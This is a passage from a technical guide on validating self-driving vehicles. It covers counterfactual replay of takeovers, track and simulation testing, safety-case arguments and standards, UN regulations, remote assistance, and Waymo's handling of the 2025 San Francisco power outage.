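A clean record with a safety driver on board reflects the driver's work as well as the controller's. Counterfactual simulation replays takeovers to estimate what the controller would have done alone.

The most detailed public example comes from Waymo. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analyse 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles. For each takeover, they proceeded as follows:

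1. They started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration, using the software version that was driving at the time.
2. They fed in the recorded sensor data and calculated how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
3. They checked whether its path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
4. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
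5. If contact still occurred, they estimated its severity.

The fourth step prevents false collisions. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The recording then shows the car behind keeping its speed. In a replay where the automated car slows, the car behind would hit it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, in addition to the 18 that actually happened. There was one actual contact per 340,000 miles, or one per 130,000 miles if the simulated contacts are included.

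The safety drivers also changed which kinds of collision occurred. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. In 23 of the 29 simulated contacts, the vehicles met at an angle or sideswiped each other. Five of the eight most serious events, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, happened only in simulation, so a study of actual collisions alone would have left them out.

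Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. Their model gives one response to each situation, whereas a real driver might react earlier or later. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it. For a camera-based policy, the simulator also has to generate new images for the moments after the safety driver brakes, because the recorded ones don't show what the camera would have seen if the vehicle had kept moving.

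*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) states that its recordings from driver-assistance systems cannot establish how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

Suppose the safety driver took over as a precaution ten times during the 1,000 laps of the private road. If replay shows that all ten situations would have ended safely without the takeover, the bound remains one failure per 83 km. It weakens to one per 53 km if one would have ended in a failure, and to one per 15 km if all ten would have. The team should report this range unless it has good evidence that the replays are accurate. Even then, the result depends on the safety driver having noticed every failure.

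### Why California stopped collecting disengagement counts

Many people have used disengagements per mile as a shortcut for judging safety. The California DMV counted more than 9 million test miles in its disengagement reports for December 2024 to November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the state's new rules to 28 April 2026. The rules drop disengagement reporting because, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

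The count includes unnecessary takeovers, and it also misses failures that nobody notices. Zhao and colleagues note that a driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or an unfamiliar traffic pattern makes them nervous. Developers may also interpret the reporting rule in different ways. The California DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the state definition given earlier.

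Developers in California must now report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled among the required data. The takeover rule should remove many harmless takeovers from the figures, but it may also remove some important ones, because a policy that misjudges a pedestrian's path might not count as having malfunctioned.

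### What a track can establish

Track tests give the strongest evidence when the team can measure a physical quantity. Twenty successful stops show a pass rate above 86% if the team only counts passes. But if it also measures the braking distances, and they average 9.2 m and vary by about 0.2 m, it knows that an 11 m limit leaves a wide margin. This supports a claim about how the brakes normally perform on that surface. It doesn't cover a sudden fault such as a welded relay, which the team has to look for separately.

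Track tests can also show that a fixed version of the controller handles a known scenario within a tested range. After 59 independent clean runs in which a person steps out 15 m ahead of the vehicle at a vehicle speed of 30 km/h, the team can claim a pass rate above 95% for that scenario under those conditions. The runs provide little evidence about how the controller would handle a person stepping out at 12 m.

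A third use is to check a simulator. The team repeats track runs in simulation, using the measured speed, timing and light, then compares when the policy braked and where the vehicle stopped in simulation and on the track. Suppose the simulated gap to the person is on average 0.3 m too large, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the pass criterion is a gap of 1 m, the team might require 1.7 m in simulation to allow for the average error and two standard deviations.

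The team should tune the simulator on some track runs and check it on others. It also needs to check whether the same runs fail in simulation and on the track, because a simulator can match the average gap and still miss failures like those of the racing policy that crashed only on the real track. A simulator that matches braking on a dry track needs a separate check before the team relies on it for wet roads.

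Track tests can't establish how often rare harm will occur on the open road. Researchers sometimes use data on less serious crashes, which are more frequent, to predict deaths. Koopman and Widen consider it unclear how accurate such predictions will be, partly because one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes. On a closed track, even minor crashes should be rare, and the mix of crash types depends on the scenarios the team chose.

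### Combining the evidence and looking for shared errors

Track, simulation and road evidence complement each other. Road driving shows how often situations occur and reveals new ones, a simulator can run thousands of variations of each situation, and track tests check the simulator against a real vehicle. Most of the testing is done in simulation. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020.

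The main objection to combining different kinds of evidence is that they may share the same errors. Suppose track tests and simulation each miss 10% of the controller's dangerous flaws. If their misses were independent, only 1% of flaws would escape both. But if the team uses one list of scenarios for both, and the list leaves out the situations that reveal 8% of the flaws, at least 8% will escape. For example, if every pedestrian on the list is standing or walking, neither method will show that the controller fails to recognise someone sitting on the kerb, however much distance the team simulates.

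Koopman and Widen describe a related problem with fleets, in which a power cut or a bad update can make cars with the same software fail together. This is much less likely with human drivers. Forecasts that treat each car's failures as independent could therefore be badly wrong.

The objection is a good reason not to multiply the error rates of different methods, but combined evidence is still useful because different methods catch different errors. The team can also reduce the overlap in what they miss. People outside the development team can write some of the scenarios, and recordings from other roads can supply more. A measuring system independent of the vehicle's camera can check where people and obstacles were.

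The team can also test its reasoning as a whole by writing down a prediction before the first supervised trips on the campus road. The weighted estimate for ordinary days was 0.5 failures per 100 km, so the team should expect about 2.5 in 500 km, including any identified by replaying the takeovers. If the estimate were right, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of eight or more failures, so that result would mean the tests had missed something important. A count near 2.5 would support the estimate for common failures, but 500 km is far too short to test a prediction about serious injuries.

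## Writing the safety case

In a safety case, developers have to convince someone outside their team that the first supervised trips are acceptable, and state what would show that they are not. A prediction written before those trips is a small part of the case.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the loaded vehicle stops from 30 km/h within 11 m on a dry road". Its evidence might be twenty braking distances measured on the track, and the argument is that they all fall well below 11 m. The argument assumes that the brakes will be in the same condition on the day of the trip. A folder of test reports contains only the evidence, so the reader has to guess the claim, the argument and the assumptions.

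Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, sets out a safety argument as a tree. Each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle. A "strategy" in a parallelogram explains how the lower goals together support the one above. Branches end in circles called "solutions", which refer to the evidence. Assumptions and context, such as the ODD, sit beside the goals they affect. A diamond under a goal shows that it still lacks support.

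### A case for supervised testing

The top of the example vehicle's tree for the campus road might read as follows. The limit of one failure per 10,000 km is invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

- **Goal:** With a safety driver on board, controller failures that neither the driver nor an automatic safeguard handles occur less than once per 10,000 km.
- **Context:** The campus ODD, a 30 km/h limit and one named version of the weights.
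- **Assumption:** The controller fails 0.5 times per 100 km, as the track results predict for ordinary days.
- **Strategy:** Show that the driver can make up for the controller's failures.

Koopman and Osyk divide that strategy into three claims, which the table pairs with evidence the team could collect.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is alert and can respond in time | Gaze-camera records, response times in surprise drills, measured stopping distances | A driver can look at the road without paying attention |
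| The driver handles failures adequately | 20 surprise drills without a miss | Drivers may come to expect the drills |
| The controller's failures are ones a person can manage | Track failures sorted by the warning time they leave | The road may produce other kinds of failure |

The third claim is the weakest. The track estimate is 0.5 failures per 100 km, of which 0.2 involve a person stepping out from behind a parked car. If the person steps out 15 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, the driver has 0.8 s to start braking, less than even the faster average takeover time. A driver who missed all of these failures and caught every other one would still leave one unhandled failure every 500 km, twenty times the limit. More driver training would hardly help, but slowing to 10 km/h past parked cars would give the driver 4.9 s to start braking.

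If the team does this and tests at the lower speed show the same overall failure rate, the second claim becomes the weakest. The driver has to catch 98% of failures to meet the limit, and showing that at 95% confidence takes 149 drills without a miss. The 20 drills show only that the driver catches more than 86%, so there could still be as many as one unhandled failure every 1,400 km.

An automatic brake with its own distance sensor could close the gap. If it passes 29 staged failures without a miss, the team can claim that it catches at least 90%. Combined with the driver's 86%, that gives one unhandled failure every 14,000 km, which is within the limit. But this calculation assumes that the driver also catches 86% of the failures that the brake misses. If the driver catches only half of those, there is one unhandled failure every 4,000 km. The team needs to list this assumption separately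 in the tree and test it in separate drills, with the brake switched off in the situations it handles worst.

### The top claim without a supervisor

When the vehicle operates without a safety driver, the top claim changes from "the vehicle and its safety driver are acceptably safe together" to "the vehicle is acceptably safe with nobody on board to take over". All three of Koopman and Osyk's claims no longer apply, and neither do the drills and gaze records. With the same controller and brake, unhandled failures would occur as often as once every 2,000 km, so the automatic safeguards alone would have to catch 98% of failures to meet the old limit.

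Once the driver is removed, the safety case also has to show that the vehicle can detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), reach an acceptable stopping place with a partial fault, and detect that it has been in a collision. Someone also has to take over the small jobs that the driver did without being asked, such as noticing a loose wheel or a half-closed gate.

### What the main frameworks ask of learned components

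No framework supplies the argument ready-made. They differ mostly in which part of the problem they cover.

| Framework | Edition | Subject | What it asks of a learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | An argument covering training data, robustness and the effects of changes |
| AMLAS | 2021 | The safety argument for one machine-learning component | Evidence from each stage of development |
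| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm that occurs although nothing has broken | A search for conditions that expose the component's limits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements, control of data, testing and monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and validation of Level 3 and 4 systems | Evidence that the component is safe as part of the whole vehicle |

UL 4600 lists topics and known pitfalls that the safety case has to address, and it requires independent assessment. It doesn't set pass/fail criteria for driving performance. The lists help find omissions, but a case can address every item and still contain a poor argument.

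AMLAS, from the University of York, is the most specific about the network itself. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the example vehicle, the first two stages might produce the requirement "start braking at least 30 m from a person standing in the lane". The data stage involves checking whether the images include people sitting on the kerb or standing in shade. Verification then uses data that the developers did not have during training. AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, so it fits a policy cloned from a driver more easily than one trained by reward, whose training data depend on the policy's own actions.

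ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards that arise without a fault. For example, low sun can blind a camera that a conventional fault analysis would find to be working, and the policy may drive on. Developers who follow the standard reduce the known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 connects that work, and the older functional safety standard ISO 26262, to how a network is trained. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 provides a way to determine when a team has found enough of the unknown situations.

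Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. The last claim is unusual, and sensible given how much Uber's management contributed to the Tempe crash. But Aurora published the claims without most of the evidence, so outsiders can check only the structure of the argument. Aurora also reported its progress towards launch as the percentage of work on the claims it had completed. This figure is useful for planning but does not measure risk, since the last unfinished claim may be the one most important to safety.

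### Two United Nations instruments

The rules adopted on 24 June 2026 make a safety case an international requirement, through two instruments with parallel technical content.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who checks the vehicle | A type-approval authority | Depends on national law |
| Legal status | Due to enter into force around 30 January 2027 | Established on 24 June 2026, but needs national rules to take effect |

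UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The treaty notification for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July 2026, instead gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period. Members that object, or that give notice that they will not yet apply it, are not bound from that date.

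The global technical regulation has no comparable starting date for manufacturers. According to the session report from GlobalAutoRegs, twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU and the United States, and three abstained. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot. China already has a national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

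### What the rules require

The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) quotes the central standard of Regulation No. 185: the system must be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". The department considers this a stricter standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A fleet that only matched average death rates would therefore fall short. There is no settled way to measure the difference. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without presuming that any one method is better.

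The manufacturer's duties fall into five parts:

1. **Safety management system.** The company needs audited processes for managing risk over the system's whole life, including risks from its suppliers.
2. **Testing.** It has to combine simulation, track tests and real-world driving, and show that its test environments, including the simulator, are credible.
3. **Safety case.** It has to describe the system and its safety concept, then support its claims with arguments and evidence.
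4. **Fallback.** As AUTOCRYPT summarises the text, a feature that relies on a fallback user has to check that the user is ready before handing over. If the user does not respond, the vehicle has to reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. A feature without a fallback user can never count on a handover.
5. **In-service monitoring.** The company has to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones and send periodic reports on wider trends. The vehicle also has to record safety-relevant data.

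The most detailed public commentary is a section-by-section review of the January 2026 draft of the global regulation by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group. The draft required a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. That rule would have prohibited the Cruise robotaxi from pulling over. The Alliance objects that help may be far away in parts of the United States. This is a fair concern for a car stranded on a fast road, but moving is unsafe if the vehicle cannot determine whether someone is underneath it.

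The Alliance also objects to the draft's statement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no system can guarantee that. The final wording may differ from the draft in places. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records changes made as late as June to the fallback and data-recording provisions of the parallel UN regulation.

### How a regulator checks the case

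The authority audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and reviews the safety case, and may also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. The scenarios could be inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and some could be simulated. For the example vehicle, the assessor might test the claim that "the monitor stops the vehicle before the end of the approved road" by driving it towards the end of that road in the rain.

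Another proposal in the same set would require manufacturers to find the root cause of collisions during their real-world testing or the confirmatory tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. A third proposal is to judge coverage by combining the environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, because no single list is enough. None of these proposals sets a number of tests, and the Alliance complains that manufacturers could face an "infinite test space" because the draft does not say how many foreseeable scenarios are sufficient. The complaint is reasonable, but a fixed list would bring back the problem of controllers tuned to known tests.

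These checks work differently in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA intervenes mainly through enforcement and defect investigations after vehicles are on the road. The Alliance says that NHTSA has no legal authority to approve a safety case before deployment. The Alliance would prefer document reviews and audits. Consumer Reports (2026) warns that without independent evaluation, the manufacturer alone would decide whether a system is safe enough, and the safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

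### Arguing for the conclusion the author wants

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. They had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm it.

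A team that has spent two years on a controller will tend to look for evidence that the vehicle is ready and stop looking once it has enough. Independent review is the usual remedy, but its value depends on who the reviewer is. The Alliance notes that the UN draft did not specify whether reviewers must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need or who is responsible if they approve an unsafe system. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, partly to protect trade secrets. Internal reviewers have better access to the evidence, but they share an employer with the team they review, and Uber's example shows that an internal safety role can achieve little when nobody with authority fills it. An outside reviewer with full access would be better for the first driverless trip, even if internal reviewers handle routine updates.

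Reviewers do more good if the case includes the arguments against itself. Safety engineers call a specific reason why a claim might be false a defeater, and the 2021 edition of the GSN standard has symbols for such challenges. For the claim that the driver handles failures adequately, the defeaters might be:

- The drivers expected the drills, because an instructor always came along on drill days.
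- All 20 drills used the same foam figure.
- The drills took place in the first hour of a shift.

The team can answer the first defeater by changing the instructor's schedule and the other two with further drills. If it can't answer a defeater, it has to narrow the claim, for example to one-hour shifts, or state openly that it accepts the remaining doubt. This works only if the people writing the defeaters get credit for good ones. The Alliance's worry that lawyers could use internal safety analyses against a company also gives authors a reason to leave out their doubts.

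### How much confidence the whole case deserves

There is no sound way to give readers the single confidence figure they will want for the whole argument. Suppose a case relies on ten measured bounds, each at 95% confidence, with independent errors. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Some of those errors would be harmless, but others would invalidate the top claim. This calculation also leaves out claims that have no error rate, such as "the list of scenarios is complete", and these are often the weakest.

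Some researchers propose assigning a probability to every claim and combining them. This forces authors to admit that they are unsure, but the result can look far more precise than the judgements behind it. A small team does better to identify the claim that would do the most damage if false, and spend the next week testing it. In the supervised case, that was first the claim about warning time and then the one about the driver's catch rate, and a combined percentage would have hidden both.

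### When retraining or the road makes a claim false

A safety case describes one version of the vehicle. After retraining, the filter's proof and the evidence about the brakes can remain valid, but the track results do not, and the drills may not either if the new policy fails in ways that drivers have not learned to recognise. The team should therefore record which version of the weights each piece of evidence applies to, so that an update automatically reopens every claim that depends on the old weights. The Alliance warns that heavy documentation could slow improvements or freeze a design. This is a real problem for a team that retrains every week, and one answer is to release fewer versions to the road than it trains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has left thresholds for system updates on its list of future topics.

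The world can also change while the weights stay the same. UL 4600 therefore asks for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims, with thresholds that show when a claim no longer holds. Distance driven is not one, because no value of it would prove a claim false. Draft inputs to the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also use such indicators for monitoring after deployment. The example vehicle might have these, with invented thresholds:

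| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People step out from behind parked cars twice per 100 km | Such encounters in the last 200 km | 9 |
| The policy starts braking 30 m from a person in full view | Distance at which braking starts | Below 25 m, once |
| The driver watches the road | Glances away of 2 s or longer | 3 in an hour |
| The driver catches failures that the brake misses | Failures that both miss | 1 |

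The first threshold shows how a team can choose such numbers. If the assumption is right, a 200 km stretch should include four encounters on average, with only about a 2% chance of nine or more. At the start of term, when the rate rises to eight per 100 km, about 98% of 200 km stretches would include nine or more. The indicator would reveal the false assumption within about seven hours of driving, probably before anyone was hurt.

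The team needs to agree beforehand on what it will do if a reading crosses a threshold, such as driving the whole road at 10 km/h until it has revised the case. The independent reviewer should receive the readings too, because a team behind schedule may find it easier to raise a threshold than to stop driving.

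## Removing the supervisor from the vehicle and keeping watch afterwards

The safety driver does several jobs, and another person or system must take over each one before the seat can be empty. A sensible plan therefore removes the driver in stages. The table gives one possible order for the example vehicle.

| Stage | Who can step in | Evidence wanted before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised trips on the campus road | Safety driver | Replayed takeovers and staged failures show that the automatic safeguards catch enough without the driver |
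| Empty vehicle on the private road | Lookout with the wireless stop | The vehicle detects injected faults and stops by itself, even with the radio link off |
| Empty vehicle on the campus road | Remote staff | It stops only in acceptable places, and staff answer its requests in time |
| Employees as passengers | Remote staff | Passengers can call for help, stop the trip and get out safely |
| Public service | Remote staff | Monitoring continues for as long as the vehicle runs |

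The first stage can take a long time because the automatic safeguards must now catch 149 staged failures without a miss to meet the limit in the safety case.

The second stage mostly tests equipment. When a part fails, a safety driver can still brake or steer to the verge, but an empty vehicle needs a backup for that part. Before its driverless track runs, the truck developer Waabi built backup systems and fault monitoring into its vehicles and developed a way to manage trips remotely.

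Outside review is most useful just before the third stage. The testing company TÜV SÜD endorsed Motional for operating with an empty driver's seat in Las Vegas (Motional, 2021). Motional reported that its staff spent more than 100,000 hours on the evaluation, which is a measure of effort rather than risk.

### Nuro and Tesla

Nuro supplies the driving software for electric SUVs that Lucid builds and Uber plans to offer in its app. Supervised road tests began in December 2025, according to PhocusWire (2026). The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reports that Uber employees could ride from April 2026, with a safety operator still at the wheel.

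California granted Nuro a driverless testing permit in May. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* reports that the permit is limited to two counties and speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, reports that Nuro ran the vehicles without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas, in tests that included pedestrians and other road users who ignored right of way.

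*Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the first driverless tests of Uber's Lucid robotaxi on public roads, announced on 24 November, cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will ride next, and the public early in 2027. *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that the partners had originally aimed for the end of 2026, and that the vehicles in Houston still have safety operators.

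Tesla's move to unsupervised cars in Austin is harder to date. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* only that the fleet appeared to be operating without supervision. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is unsupervised, because Tesla's early Austin service had a monitor in the passenger seat.

The companies' instructions for police and firefighters give the clearest first-hand account of how the vehicles are meant to behave. The table compares Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) with Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026). The last two rows come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which is based on answers from seven US companies.

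| | Nuro | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Roads without a driver | Surface streets up to 45 mph | All public roads, including freeways |
| Weather | Light rain, light to moderate fog | Light to moderate rain, fog and snow |
| After a collision | Does not try to drive itself; staff tow it | Stays put until people at the scene have finished investigating |
| Moving the vehicle remotely | May be possible on request | Possible |
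| One-way communication delay | 200 ms | Not given |
| How often remote staff intervene | Withheld | Withheld |

Both collision rules would have kept the Cruise robotaxi from pulling over, provided it detected the collision. Nuro's smaller ODD is also easier to support with evidence, since tests on surface streets show little about freeway driving.

The lack of intervention figures in these plans matters, even though the plans are not safety cases and nobody should expect them to contain failure rates. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles send requests for help, so an outsider can't tell whether this happens once a month or every ten minutes.

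### Driving, advising and stopping from a distance

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates or brakes the vehicle in real time, whereas remote assistance leaves the driving to the vehicle. A remote stop only halts the vehicle.

Companies give their remote staff different amounts of control. Waymo describes its remote staff as advisers who never steer. TechSpot reports that Tesla's staff may take control as a last resort, but only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

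The speed limit makes sense given the delays. Suppose a remote operator is watching the example vehicle travel at 30 km/h when a person steps out in front of it. The table uses Nuro's 200 ms delay in each direction and the two average takeover times for drivers inside a vehicle.

| Stage | Operator who takes 1.14 s | Operator who takes 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|
| Picture travels out and command travels back (0.4 s) | 3.3 m | 3.3 m |
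| Operator responds | 9.5 m | 22.7 m |
| Brakes act (0.2 s) | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |
| Total | 21.4 m | 34.6 m |

The network adds little delay compared with the human response, though a worse connection adds more. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists a worst case of 500 ms one way for May Mobility, and the vehicle would travel another 8.3 m during a one-second round trip.

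All this assumes somebody is already watching. If staff needed five seconds to connect, the example vehicle would travel 42 m in that time. A remote person therefore can't replace the safety driver for sudden hazards, which the on-board safeguards have to handle alone.

Remote assistance is better suited to questions that can wait, such as whether a stationary vehicle may pass a badly parked van. A 250 ms delay hardly matters in that case, but a wrong or outdated answer does. If the reply takes ten seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s will have moved 15 m.

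The companies all told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. However, the report cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. An on-board check can reject advice only if it detects the problem. In this case, the vehicle had to obey the sign as well as avoid other road users.

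An assistant who sees only the feed from the example vehicle's single camera also has the same blind spots as the policy. A second camera at a different angle would help both the assistant and the monitor.

### Limiting remote driving to places where the vehicle can stop itself

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that checking the mobile network, as operators usually do, is the wrong way to decide where to allow remote driving, because nobody can guarantee a radio link.

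Its main example is a construction site outside the automated system's ODD. The vehicle stops and calls a remote operator, who drives it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated system is in conditions it was never designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be good enough. Some of the same researchers judged it unsafe in earlier simulations with another vehicle following on an urban road.

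They propose giving remote driving its own ODD, limited to places where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. A dedicated system could perform the manoeuvre, even if it could not complete the trip. The safety argument then depends on that system rather than the network.

The example vehicle's dedicated system might be a distance sensor and a verified braking program, with remote driving limited to 10 km/h. With the 300 ms timeout used earlier, the vehicle stops within 2.2 m after losing the link. The team would still have to exclude level crossings and blind bends.

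The drawback is that remote driving becomes unavailable in some of the places where a stuck vehicle most needs it. That is probably acceptable if a recovery crew can come instead. Under Nuro's plan, a vehicle in snow, heavy rain or heavy fog stops until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. The plan does not cover how the vehicle would stop safely if the remote link then failed.

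### When many vehicles ask for help at once

One assistant can look after many vehicles as long as they rarely need help at the same time. If each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 s to answer, an assistant responsible for 20 vehicles is busy for only ten minutes an hour.

Now suppose a power cut causes each vehicle to send a request after every 7.5 minutes of driving. The assistant needs ten minutes to answer all 20 vehicles once, so each vehicle drives for 7.5 minutes and then stops for 2.5. At any time, five of the 20 are blocking the road. With 40 vehicles per assistant, a round takes 20 minutes and each vehicle stops for 12.5 of them, so 25 are blocking the road, five times as many as with 20 vehicles.

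Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out and had not adapted them to its current scale.

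Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and some were probably caused by ordinary congestion.

Some of the stops affected other people, according to city records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One blocked vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

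| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, with no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatch of the ambulance that a Waymo vehicle later blocks |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports |

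The two accounts measure different things. Waymo's count comes from its vehicles' logs, but the company published no locations or durations. The city's count includes locations but leaves out incidents that staff were too busy to record. SFMTA acknowledges that it often can't separate the effect of the vehicles from that of the power cut. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

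Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the outage an "operational management failure". That seems right, and it means track testing with a single vehicle would not have revealed the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile networks also failed, so extra assistants could not have connected to every vehicle. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

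Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its vehicles make requests less often. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The city wants state regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and exercises to test them.

### Indicators, incident reports and grounding

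Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. The records show no injuries, so a system that reports only crashes would have missed the incident.

Useful leading indicators for a driverless fleet include how long vehicles and emergency services wait for an answer, requests per vehicle-hour, hard braking and the number of vehicles that staff have to retrieve. California's utilities commission already collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but companies claim confidentiality for the details. The two-minute threshold also excludes short but serious stops, such as a vehicle blocking a fire engine for 110 s, and may include minor ones, such as a three-minute wait in a quiet lane.

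An alarm on the request rate could detect a surge quickly with few false alarms. The 20 vehicles in the example make 20 requests an hour on an ordinary day, or fewer than two every five minutes on average. If requests arrive independently, an alarm set at eight requests in five minutes would give a false alarm about once every ten days. In the power cut, it would usually sound within the first five minutes, whereas Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after its requests surged.

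The team should decide beforehand what each warning leads to. These rules are invented:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A vehicle injures someone, or moves off after a collision without permission | Ground every vehicle with the same software until the cause is known |
| One vehicle fails a brake or emergency stop check | Ground that vehicle and inspect the others |
| Requests wait longer than a minute | Accept no new trips and send vehicles to parking places |
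| The policy brakes late for a person in full view | Put safety drivers back on every vehicle with those weights |

The first and last rules apply to the whole fleet because the vehicles share their weights.

Grounding a fleet needs its own plan, because telling every vehicle to stop at once could block the streets. Waymo directed its vehicles to park and brought them back to depots in waves, yet the city received most reports after the company had suspended service. The team should rehearse the return to the depot, including with the mobile network switched off.

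Bringing back the safety driver also requires a vehicle that a person can drive. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* describes a two-seat vehicle that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. If such a vehicle develops a problem that calls for supervision, its operator has to take it out of service or use other vehicles.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

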